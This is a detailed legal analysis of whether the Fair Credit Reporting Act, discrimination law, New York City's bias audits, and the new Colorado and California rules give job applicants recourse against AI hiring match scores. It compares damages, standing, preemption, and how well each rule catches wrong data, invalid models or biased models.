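The CFPB has spent much of its time since early 2025 in court over its survival. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026) reports that Russell Vought, its acting director, tried in his first months to dismiss 90 percent of the staff and refused to request new funding. The federal appeals court in Washington blocked a later attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the workforce, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, June 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a plan to lay off about half of the remaining employees, which the appeals court sent to a trial judge to review first.

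In July a judge approved an agreement between the CFPB and its union that paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The president had nominated Brian Johnson, who worked at the agency during the first Trump administration. At his confirmation hearing, Johnson said he had an "open mind" about how many workers the agency needs, according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*.

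Staff departures have already hampered the CFPB's work. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* describes a federal audit that found the agency slow to fix serious security weaknesses and unable to track its data consistently. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 1, 2026 report from Congress's audit office, covers significant changes to the agency's priorities and workforce.

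The CFPB is still active. Reiter describes it increasing its supervision of small financial institutions that serve low-income communities and issuing a rule that makes it harder for immigrants to get loans. A spokesperson told Reiter that Vought was returning the agency to its legal limits. None of the activity Reiter describes concerns screening vendors, and an applicant's complaint to the CFPB about a match score probably won't lead to a lawsuit.

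The FTC is the more likely enforcer, and its case against RentGrow shows that it still brings these cases under the current administration. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, reminded background-check companies of their duty to take reasonable steps toward accuracy. But only two commissioners voted on the case, compared with five on HireRight's in 2012. The case was also slow. RentGrow had been receiving disputes about misleading records since at least 2018, and the FTC's investigation was well under way by January 2024, two and a half years before the lawsuit.

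The amounts are also modest. RentGrow's penalty equals the statutory maximum for about 450 violations, although the company sold reports to thousands of landlords and property managers. The eight settlements in the table total $33.7 million over 14 years, including the $11 million for TransUnion's consumers. Equifax has agreed to pay about three times that total to settle one private class action over wrong credit scores issued during a three-week period.

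## Private lawsuits, damages and state laws

Applicants can sue vendors and employers under the FCRA without waiting for the FTC or the CFPB to act. Suits over credit reports are already common. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* attributes a 2025 peak in federal consumer protection cases partly to credit reporting disputes. A person with a low match score has a harder case than a person whose credit report lists a false debt, because she will struggle to prove what harm the score caused and the vendor can plausibly argue that it thought the Act did not apply.

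### What an applicant can win

An applicant who wins a suit against a vendor or employer that negligently violated the Act can recover her actual damages, costs and reasonable lawyer's fees under 15 U.S.C. § 1681o, *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case over one lost interview. But actual damages are hard to show. In the example with 1,000 applicants and 10 jobs, an average applicant had a 1 percent chance of a job even if recruiters read every application. The person ranked 400th would have to persuade a jury that she would have gotten one of the jobs, or that the violation harmed her in some other way.

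An applicant doesn't need to prove a loss if the violation was willful. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681n, *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*, she can recover between $100 and $1,000 instead of actual damages, plus punitive damages and attorney's fees. Class actions over hiring software depend on this section because thousands of applicants can claim similar sums without each proving what would have happened to her application if the law had been followed.

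Under section 1681p, an applicant must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself. The five-year limit could matter a good deal for scores that applicants never see. If a vendor scored someone in March 2022 and she first hears about it in April 2027, it is too late to sue.

Private plaintiffs probably cannot enforce § 1681m, which requires the notice after a rejection. In 2003 Congress added a sentence saying that §§ 1681n and 1681o do not apply to violations of "this section." Most courts take that to mean all of § 1681m, though a few early trial court rulings limited it to the subsection where the sentence appears. Job applicants can still sue over the certification, the disclosure form and the copy of the report, which § 1681b requires. Renters lose more, since the notice after a rejection is the only one a landlord owes them.

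### Reasonable mistakes about the law

In Safeco v. Burr, the insurance case that interpreted "based on," the U.S. Supreme Court also held that "willfully" includes recklessness. Judges apply an objective test, asking whether the company took an unjustifiably high risk that it knew about or that was so obvious that it should have known. A company that misreads the Act is reckless only if its reading carried a much higher risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would have.

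Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it believed that § 1681m did not cover initial applications. The justices disagreed, but the statute's wording left some room for Safeco's view, the trial judge had accepted it, and neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had given clear guidance. According to the Federal Bar Association (2007), Safeco had violated the statute but avoided civil liability.

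A screening vendor could be in a similar position. A judge could reject the argument, reported by MLex, that Eightfold only supplies software for employers' own use, but still find it reasonable because no appeals court has ruled on match scores, the FTC staff's 1997 letter excluded some software sellers, and the CFPB withdrew the only document that dealt directly with algorithmic scores for hiring.

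A vendor has won this way before. In *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services*, the defendant sold lenders reports on borrowers' property. In 2011 the trial judge ruled that no reasonable jury could find a willful violation, because the company's belief that the FCRA did not apply to its business was not unreasonable. The judge did not decide whether the belief was correct. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling in 2012.

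If judges resolve match score cases this way, the law will stay unsettled and the next vendor can use the same defense. A ruling that the Act covers match scores would end that defense for similar vendors, at least in courts bound by the ruling. Later vendors may therefore pay a lot, even though the first to lose on coverage may pay little.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* allege that Eightfold had lawyers to consult, yet no evidence from the time shows that it determined its conduct was lawful. Under an objective test, this probably doesn't matter if Eightfold's reading of the statute was reasonable. The plaintiffs also argue that the statute states the certification requirement clearly, but it is clear only to a company that already knows it is a consumer reporting agency.

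The defense is much weaker for a vendor that adds court records to applications, because background-check companies have long had to follow the Act when they do the same thing. Even with the defense, a vendor whose reading of the Act was merely careless could owe actual damages for negligence, if a plaintiff can prove them.

### When a federal court will hear the case

Federal courts hear only cases in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has created a right to sue. Thomas Robins sued the people-search site Spokeo over a profile that, he said, wrongly described him as a married, well-off father with a job and a graduate degree. In Spokeo v. Robins (2016), the Supreme Court said that a bare procedural violation is not enough, and gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that would rarely hurt anyone. The justices left the question of whether Robins had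 been harmed to the Ninth Circuit, which found in 2017 that he had.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to a class action in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's report flagged him as a possible match to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent businesses reports with such alerts on only 1,853 of them during the period covered by the suit. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority found that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm, because the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files.

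Ramirez also complained about how TransUnion disclosed the alerts, which it mailed to people separately from the rest of their files and without the summary of rights (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). All 8,185 people had received defective mailings, but Orrick (2021) notes that only Ramirez had shown harm on these claims. Under the ruling, every class member needs standing to recover damages, and Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) calls it one of the most significant class-action decisions in recent years.

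If a vendor scores an applicant but never sends the score because the employer cancels the opening, she is in the same position as the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose credit files were not sent to third parties. A federal court would almost certainly dismiss her claim for lack of standing. The outcome is less clear for an applicant ranked 400th whose score the vendor sent but no recruiter viewed. The majority in Ramirez compared a misleading credit alert to defamation and noted that courts generally require evidence that someone actually read the statement. The vendor would argue that this applicant also lacks standing because nobody read her score.

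The comparison with defamation doesn't fit a ranking well, though. A false alert hurts people when a car dealer reads it, while a low rank hurts an applicant because the recruiter stops reading before reaching her application. She should therefore argue that she lost the chance to be considered, which is a practical harm and not just a reputational one. She would need some evidence that a recruiter would otherwise have opened her application, such as the employer's practice before it bought the software. An applicant who got the job would have trouble showing any harm.

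Kistler and Bhaumik don't allege that their scores were wrong, so they can't simply copy Ramirez's successful claim. Their complaint alleges invasions of privacy, lost opportunities to review and correct the reports, and rejections that relied on the scores. The privacy theory is weak for a résumé that an applicant meant the employer to read. It is stronger for location data or online profiles, if the plaintiffs can prove that Eightfold used that information.

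Eightfold moved the case to federal court, but persuading the judge that nobody was harmed would only send it back to state court, where the Constitution's injury requirement for federal lawsuits does not apply. State courts may also require an injury, however. Two California appeals courts, in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022) and *Muha v. Experian* (2024), required a concrete injury for FCRA claims in state court. In *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc.* (2026), another California appeals panel doubted their reasoning and declined to follow them, but that case concerned a California statute.

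### California's stricter statute

California's ICRAA defines "investigative consumer report" more broadly than the FCRA, which limits the term to reports that rely on personal interviews. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.2* shows that the California term covers information on character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living "obtained through any means," apart from certain credit information. An ordinary background check qualifies, and a match score probably does if it bears on personal characteristics.

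California's definition of an agency is also broader. According to Kistler and Bhaumik, it covers "collecting," "transmitting" and "communicating" information about consumers, not just assembling or evaluating it. A vendor that denies evaluating anyone would still have to explain why sending the employer a ranked list is not communicating. A more useful defense could be to dispute whether a score is the kind of report the statute covers.

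California, like the FCRA, requires an employer to give the applicant a stand-alone disclosure and get her written permission. The California form must also state the purpose of the report, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, summarize her right to inspect the agency's files, and give the agency's name, address, telephone number and website. A PayPal applicant would learn from such a form that Eightfold was going to report on her, and whom to call, before the software scored her, but she would not learn how the model works.

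The remedy is also much larger. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists it as actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, "except in the case of class actions," plus costs and lawyer's fees. The minimum was $300 in 1975. Legislators raised it to $2,500 in 1998, amid concern that $300 did too little to encourage accuracy, and to $10,000 in 2001. In 1975 the state's consumer affairs department justified having a minimum by asking, "what damages are sustained when credit is denied?" Applicants who want compensation for a low score have the same difficulty measuring their losses.

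Wal-Mart offered Tina Parsonage a job as a sales associate in 2018, subject to a background check, and gave her a 14-page disclosure that listed six agencies instead of the one that would produce the report. The report contained an error about a driving offense, but Wal-Mart hired her anyway. She sued for $10,000, and the trial judge ruled that she had suffered no injury. The California Court of Appeal reversed on February 4, 2026, holding that a plaintiff needs to show only a violation of the statute to sue.

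Two weeks earlier, another panel had reached the same conclusion in Yeh v. Barrington Pacific, a case about renters. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs had become tenants and did not allege any inaccuracies. Akin Gump's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required* warns that the rulings expose California employers and landlords to claims for at least $10,000 per violation.

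The $10,000 also doesn't depend on willfulness. Legislators removed the word "negligently" from an early draft of the statute, and only punitive damages require gross negligence or worse. A vendor could therefore persuade a judge that its misreading of the law was reasonable, pay nothing under § 1681n, and still owe $10,000 to a Californian who sued individually. Violations that make a report more favorable are an exception, so if a vendor's careless procedures raised someone's score from 2.5 to 4.0, she could not collect for that failure.

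### Other states, and what federal law overrides

New Hampshire's reporting law follows the FCRA more closely but sets a higher minimum for willful violations. The New Hampshire General Court's *Civil Liability for Willful Noncompliance* provides for actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and fees. That minimum is ten times the federal one. An applicant would still have to prove willfulness, so a vendor would presumably argue there too that its reading of the law was reasonable.

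Section 1681t preserves state laws that are consistent with the FCRA, except on certain listed subjects, where states may not add requirements. These subjects include a user's duties under § 1681m(a) after an adverse action, the deadlines for reinvestigating disputes, and the contents of reports. For the deadlines and contents, the section exempts state laws that were in effect on September 30, 1996. The employer's duties to disclose, get permission and send a copy of the report before rejection are in § 1681b(b), which is not on the list, so federal law probably doesn't preempt the ICRAA's consent rules unless courts adopt the CFPB's broad 2025 reading.

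A new state law requiring employers to explain low scores in rejection letters would be easier to challenge as preempted, since it would add to the duties of someone taking adverse action. But a vendor that has argued that its scores are not consumer reports would struggle to claim that the FCRA already regulates rejections based on them.

### A vendor that scored 100,000 people

Suppose a vendor scored 100,000 applicants without the required certifications, including 10,000 Californians whom the ICRAA also protects. The table counts one violation per person and leaves out punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

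| Claim | People | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA, negligent | 100,000 | Whatever loss each can prove | Unknown, probably small |
| FCRA, willful, minimum | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| FCRA, willful, maximum | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| ICRAA, if everyone sues individually | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| ICRAA, if 2 percent sue individually | 200 | $10,000 | $2 million |
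| ICRAA, class action | 10,000 | Whatever loss each can prove | Unknown, probably small |

Punitive damages could make the federal figures much larger. The jury in Ramirez awarded each class member $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, over $60 million in all. At that rate, a class of 100,000 would receive about $734 million in total. The Ninth Circuit cut the Ramirez award to about $40 million, and the Supreme Court then ruled that most of the class lacked standing.

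The two $100 million figures cannot simply be added. According to FindLaw, a company facing a pending FCRA suit "shall not be subject to suit for the same act or omission" under the ICRAA's damages section, and a final judgment in the FCRA suit bars a later ICRAA claim. Kistler and Bhaumik bring both claims in one complaint. Eightfold could argue that the FCRA claim blocks the ICRAA claim, and the plaintiffs could answer that the rule bars only separate lawsuits.

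The class action exception reduces the California figure further. Kistler and Bhaumik mention the $10,000 in their complaint but not the exception, although they propose a class action. If the judge refused to let them represent a class, each could probably still seek $10,000 for herself.

Individual suits can come in batches. Parsonage's lawyer had filed similar claims against Wal-Mart for 141 named plaintiffs, worth $1.41 million if each won once, and Bernuy v. Bridge Property Management, which reached the California Court of Appeal, was one of 27 consolidated cases. Each plaintiff could also win more than $10,000 under the ICRAA, because there is little case law on whether that amount applies to each report or each violation, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) by Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers.

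Class settlements are far below the table's figures mainly because the plaintiffs might lose. Suppose both sides think the applicants have a one-in-two chance of proving that the Act covers the vendor and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of proving willfulness. The applicants then have a one-in-eight chance of winning. If a jury would award $400 to each of 100,000 class members, or $40 million, the claim is worth about $5 million on average, which is $50 a person before lawyers' fees. If the vendor never sent 20,000 of the scores to an employer, those applicants lack standing, which reduces the class to 80,000 people and the claim's value to $4 million.

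Equifax could hardly deny that it was a consumer reporting agency, yet its settlement over miscalculated credit scores comes to $25 per person for about four million people, a quarter of the $100 minimum. A hiring vendor can dispute both whether the law covers it and whether any violation was willful, so applicants who sue one have less bargaining power. They would have more if an appeals court ruled that match scores are consumer reports, because vendors that ignored the ruling could no longer claim that their reading of the law was reasonable.

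## Whether these duties oversee a ranking model

If a court rules that match scores are consumer reports, a vendor like Eightfold would have to follow the whole FCRA. Whether applicants would then have oversight of the model depends on what "oversight" means. An applicant can check their own record and get a missing degree restored, but that doesn't test whether the software ranks women below equally good men, as a regulator might. A law can provide for one kind of check without the other, so the Act needs to be assessed on each separately.

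### The Act's grades on eight questions

| Question | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant learn that a model scored her? | Partly | The forms mention a consumer report and the final notice names the vendor, but neither has to mention a model |
| Can she see the data the model used? | Mostly | The vendor must show her its file, but only what it has kept |
| Can she see the score? | Yes, before a rejection | The employer owes her a copy, though the vendor may be able to withhold the score |
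| Does she get reasons? | No | Lenders must give reasons, but employers need not |
| Can she correct errors? | Partly | She can correct wrong data, but probably not a poor prediction |
| Does anyone check that the score predicts job performance? | No | No provision expressly requires a test of the predictions |
| Does anyone check for bias against a group? | No | The employer only promises to obey discrimination law |
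| Does anyone review the model before employers use it? | No | Vendors need no license, registration or audit |

The Act handles questions about one person's record fairly well but questions about the model badly. Even if all 950 applicants whose applications nobody opened used every right they have, nobody would know whether the model picks good workers.

The most debatable question is whether these duties require a vendor to check its scores against job performance. Section 1681e(b) requires reasonable procedures, and a plaintiff could argue that reasonable procedures for a predictive score include testing its predictions. Judges have examined software under this rule before. In *People Analytics and the Regulation of Information*, Kim and Hanson describe a 1982 appeals ruling against an agency that let a computer program add information to people's records without adequately checking that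 the information was about them. Appeals courts disagree about who must prove whether the procedures were reasonable once a plaintiff has shown an error. Where the agency must prove it, a vendor might have to explain its testing in court.

But a plaintiff must first show that the report about her was inaccurate, and a poor prediction probably isn't an inaccuracy. A vendor that handles data carefully would therefore face little risk under this rule, even if its model were worthless.

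### How well people correct their own records

Even the better grades depend on people using their rights and companies responding properly. Most of the evidence concerns credit reports and criminal records, which are easier to check than a match score, so the results are probably near the best an applicant could expect.

For a 2012 study that Congress ordered, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a research associate, who helped them find possible errors. The researchers encouraged them to dispute any that could affect their credit. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, then rescored the reports. According to the FTC, one in four participants found an error that might affect their scores, and one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. Scores changed for slightly more than one in 10 people. They changed by more than 25 points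 for about one in 20 and by more than 100 points for one in 250, or about four people.

The dispute process worked fairly well in this study, since four out of five people who filed disputes got some change. But they had a helper, and a person usually knows whether she owes a debt. The researchers also counted changes the bureaus made, with no independent record of which items were accurate. A bureau must delete an item it cannot verify, so some of the deleted items may have been correct.

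For a study published in 2024, the criminologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart did have an independent record: the official criminal histories of 101 people in New Jersey, which the state links to fingerprints. They ordered a background check on each person from a company regulated under the FCRA and looked up the same people through an unregulated data provider. Both sources did badly. According to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, more than half of the participants had at least one charge reported that was not theirs, and about 90 percent had a real charge missing. One man with two old drug convictions had another man's record, including a charge of attempted murder, attributed to him for decades because both had used similar aliases.

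The sample was not typical of job applicants. According to Criminal Legal News, everyone in it had at least one prior charge and came to the researchers through legal aid organizations. Applicants with no record have no charges for a report to leave out. The finding about false charges is still troubling, because the regulated company was supposed to aim for maximum possible accuracy. Lageson and Stewart blame software that links records by name and birthdate. A hiring vendor that attaches online profiles to applications could also match the wrong person, and an applicant would be less likely to suspect it.

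The CFPB received about 3.9 million complaints about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion from January 2024 to June 2025, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). In about half of the complaints it forwarded to the companies, people reported an error, or a problem with an investigation, that they had already tried to resolve with the company.

About 90 percent of people said they had tried to resolve the problem before complaining, but Equifax confirmed this in roughly 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent. The CFPB also found replies that the bureaus had sent more than 1,000 times in nearly the same words. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 of the 60 days allowed to respond, on average. However, a complaint does not prove an error, and the agency attributes part of the growth in complaints to credit repair firms,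 social media advice and AI agents.

ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of these complaints in the person's favor in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025, and that by October 2025 TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Both drops coincided with the CFPB's retreat from enforcement. Equifax, which had signed a binding order about its dispute process days before the change of administration, showed no similar decline.

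The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it now redirects poorly documented ones to another channel. But Equifax presumably received much the same complaints. Although the comparison covers only three companies, a small sample, it suggests that the right to dispute depends heavily on enforcement.

Oversight also depends on staff. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes that covered 38 million items. If they had reviewed every item by hand, working 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has hired more since then but doesn't give a number.

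Nobody seems to have run a similar study on match scores. Researchers could easily count parsing errors by comparing the fields a vendor extracted with the résumés. They could not check the scores the way Lageson and Stewart checked criminal charges, against an official record, because no record exists of how well each applicant would have done the job.

### The scholarly debate

Well before anyone sued Eightfold, Citron and Pasquale (2014) objected in *The Scored Society* that credit law concerns people's credit histories and not how companies derive scores from them. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them. The FCRA gives individuals a version of that chance but provides nothing like the testing.

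Kim and Hanson took up hiring two years later. They thought vendors of screening software were likely to be consumer reporting agencies, relying partly on the trial court's ruling against Fannie Mae, which the Ninth Circuit later reversed. The reversal weakens their 2016 prediction about coverage but not their main argument, which assumes that the Act applies. They point out that a company can scrupulously follow the disclosure rules and still face few limits on what it may collect, and that nothing in the Act stops an employer from using a profile irrationally. They also found no way under the Act to challenge a discriminatory use, even though the employer promises to obey discrimination law. They concluded that the Act's procedural model was "clearly inapt" for big data.

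*How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data* views the Act more favorably, arguing that proposals for regulating big data were weaker than the FCRA, though it also criticizes reporting agencies for "messy data and fuzzy logic." Both assessments could be correct, since the Act can be stronger than those proposals and still leave the model unexamined.

More recent commentary mostly treats FCRA suits and bias suits as complements. In *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026), the law firm Holland & Hart, which advises employers, tells them to prepare for both.

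### What the Act has in its favor

Applicants can already sue under the FCRA, but they would lose that option for match scores if judges rule that the law doesn't cover them. States are adopting newer laws while that question is still open. Those laws don't necessarily let applicants sue, so the FCRA would still matter after they take effect.

The Act also applies directly to the company that builds the model. If one vendor serves 100 employers, a single order against it can change how all of them treat applicants. Kim and Hanson describe a similar case, a class action against the data broker LexisNexis over Accurint, a product with detailed profiles of more than 200 million individuals. To settle, the company agreed to split Accurint into a full report, which it would treat as a consumer report, and a limited one for locating people. The trial judge expected a significant shift in the industry's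 practices.

The Act does not cover an employer that builds its own model, and a vendor could try to avoid the Act by selling software that employers run themselves. The LexisNexis settlement changed which data went into which product but did not require anyone to test a prediction.

Plaintiffs don't have to prove bias, which makes suits cheaper and easier to win. Companies have paid considerable sums over missing or defective forms, including $12 million from Wells Fargo. In that settlement, 5,840 people received $75 each, and another 229,393 shared what remained after expenses and lawyers' fees, at most about $50 each. The threat of such a suit can persuade an employer to fix its forms, but it gives the employer no reason to find out whether its software works well, because a better model would not reduce the damages.

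### What individual rights miss

The most serious objection is that individual rights cannot reveal a pattern across applicants. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, equally qualified on average, and the top 50 contains 35 men and 15 women. The recruiters read 7 percent of the men's applications and 3 percent of the women's. A woman with a score of 2.5 gets a copy of her own report, which contains no information about the other 999 applicants.

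Applicants could respond by pooling their copies. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point, and women score 0.3 points lower on average. If 50 men and 50 women share their scores, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points. This is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the gap is hard to explain by chance.

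But that would take reports from 400 of the 1,000 applicants, who don't know each other, and the ones who volunteered might not be typical. A nonprofit might manage it for a large vendor by collecting reports from applicants to many employers. Plaintiffs in a bias suit could demand all the scores at once.

Consent also means little when an employer may reject anyone who refuses to give it, which is a good reason not to treat a signature as approval of the model. The form still has some use because it tells the applicant that a report may exist, which Kistler and Bhaumik had to work out for themselves.

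The last objection is that the paperwork could grow while nobody examines the model. An employer that fills 10 jobs might send almost 3,000 messages, none of which would show whether the ranking works. Supporters of the Act could answer that disputes give vendors a reason to keep each applicant's data and the version of the model that scored her, since they cannot recheck a score without them. An auditor would need the same records. But vendors also have a reason to delete data, because a vendor that deletes everything has less to disclose. The objection seems right that the Act could leave the model unexamined, but the Act can do some good by encouraging vendors to keep records.

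### Mobley v. Workday and discrimination law

Discrimination law comes closer to testing the model itself. Under the theory of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate, if it screens out a protected group at a substantially higher rate and the employer can't justify it as job-related and necessary for the business. Of the laws discussed so far, only this one can force a company to produce evidence that its test is related to the job.

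Applicants filed Mobley v. Workday in February 2023, in the same federal district as the Eightfold case. They argue that Workday, which has more than 11,500 clients, acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools and is therefore liable for the tools' alleged bias. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs notify other applicants and invite them to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she saw the critical issue as whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. An applicant could never answer that from her own file, because it depends on the model's overall pattern.

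The 2026 rulings have mostly gone the plaintiffs' way. In March, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the disparate-impact rule in the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants, Epstein Becker Green reports. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not, according to HR Dive, so her ruling is vulnerable on appeal. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the issue to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

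In June the judge allowed claims under California's discrimination law from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also reports that she allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability or illness. An FCRA dispute would not help an applicant who really did stop working for a year of medical treatment, because the gap in her file is accurate. Discrimination law might stop the model from counting it against her.

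Workday says that the claims are false, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it tests its products rigorously. In May a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, although the underlying data on how the tools performed is not privileged. The plaintiffs may therefore have to run their own tests.

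The main weakness of this route is that it is slow and relies on private plaintiffs. After more than three years, the parties are still exchanging evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that even before that order, the EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of AI. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an EEOC settlement with a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60, but an employer could apply that rule without AI.

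### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make bias testing routine with Local Law 144. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city unless they have ensured that it was audited for bias and have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). They must also publish the audit results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It addresses two of the FCRA's gaps by requiring an audit that tests for a pattern of bias and takes place before the tool is used.

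The audits compare results only by race and gender, so they would miss the age and disability claims in Mobley. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, much as Eightfold did in its own test. In the example with 35 men and 15 women in the top 50, half of the men and half of the women could still score above the median, and the audit would then report a perfect ratio of 1.0. But the recruiters read only the top 50, and women had a 3 percent chance of reaching it against 7 percent for men, a ratio of 0.43. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may also keep using the tool, unless the result exposes it to a discrimination claim.

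*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits under New York City's Local Law 144. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is violating the law, has concluded that its software is exempt, or uses no such software.

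The city's enforcement hasn't resolved that uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city checked the bias audits inadequately and has agreed to most of the recommendations. Local Law 144 is better designed to find a biased model, but the FCRA has changed companies' behavior more, largely because private lawyers enforce it.

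### Colorado and California from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers any technology that turns personal data into output such as a score or ranking, if the output materially influences a decision about a job, a home, a loan or certain other services. Coverage doesn't depend on whether a company is a consumer reporting agency, and it includes an employer's own model.

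An employer must disclose beforehand that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a decision against an applicant, it must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to request the product's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. An applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision.

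Under the statute, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, know the principal factors behind the software's output, and not defer to that output. But the employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." If all 950 applicants whose applications went unread asked for a review, at five minutes each, the work would take 79 hours, which is the time the software saved. An employer would surely argue that this is unreasonable, and that argument would get stronger as more applicants asked.

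Colorado also excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from its right to correction, an issue the FCRA leaves open. An applicant can correct an error about her degree but cannot demand a different score, although a reviewer could disregard it.

Colorado's new law doesn't require anyone to test the model for accuracy or bias. The original 2024 law would have required annual impact assessments and a risk management program, but Epstein Becker Green notes that the new one drops both. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needs two-fifths of one additional employee.

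A victory for the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case could weaken Colorado's notice requirement. If match scores count as consumer reports, an employer could argue that the FCRA preempts the 30-day explanation, because the explanation adds to the employer's duties after a rejection. The state could answer that it regulates the use of software, whether or not a consumer report is involved.

California has two sets of rules. Regulations under its discrimination law, in effect since October 2025, confirm that the law covers automated hiring tools. According to Holland & Hart, employers remain responsible for discriminatory results from a vendor's tool, and the vendor may count as their agent. If a tool has a disparate impact, its use must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Epstein Becker Green adds that agencies may consider whether a company tested for bias, which gives companies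 a reason to test, though the regulations don't require it.

The other set, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, takes effect on January 1, 2027. When automated technology replaces human decision-making about a job, the employer will have to give people more information and either let them opt out or document why an exception applies. The employer must also assess the risks. Whether a ranked list "replaces" human decisions is debatable. Recruiters chose among the 50 people they read about, but only the software evaluated the other 950. An employer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because its recruiters were free to keep reading.

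### Three failures among 1,000 applicants

The table compares the rules on three possible failures in the same hiring round, assuming that each law applies to the employer and the software. In the first, the parser drops one woman's accounting degree, so she gets 2.5 instead of 4.0. In the second, the model is invalid, meaning that its scores have no relation to job performance. In the third, the model is biased and puts 35 men and 15 women in the top 50, although the men and women are equally qualified.

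| Rule | Wrong degree | Invalid model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA | Yes, if she checks and the vendor kept the data | No | No |
| Discrimination law | Only if such errors fall mainly on one group | Only if the scores also disadvantage a group | Yes, if somebody sues and gets the data |
| New York City's audits | No | No | Only by race or gender, and only if the gap appears at the median |
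| Colorado's law | Yes, through correction or human review | No, though a review may rescue individuals | No, though a review may rescue individuals |
| California's privacy rules | Perhaps, for people who opt out | Perhaps, if the risk assessment examines it | Perhaps, if the risk assessment examines it |

The FCRA is among the best rules in the table for dealing with the error about the woman's degree. It is also the only one that entitles her to a copy of the report before the employer rejects her. Colorado's explanation can arrive 30 days after the rejection, when the job may already be filled.

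For the biased model, the most promising combination is an audit that covers the applicants recruiters actually read about, followed by a lawsuit if the employer ignores the result. New York's audit measures the wrong part of the list in this example because it uses the median. A plaintiff's expert could compare 7 percent with 3 percent directly.

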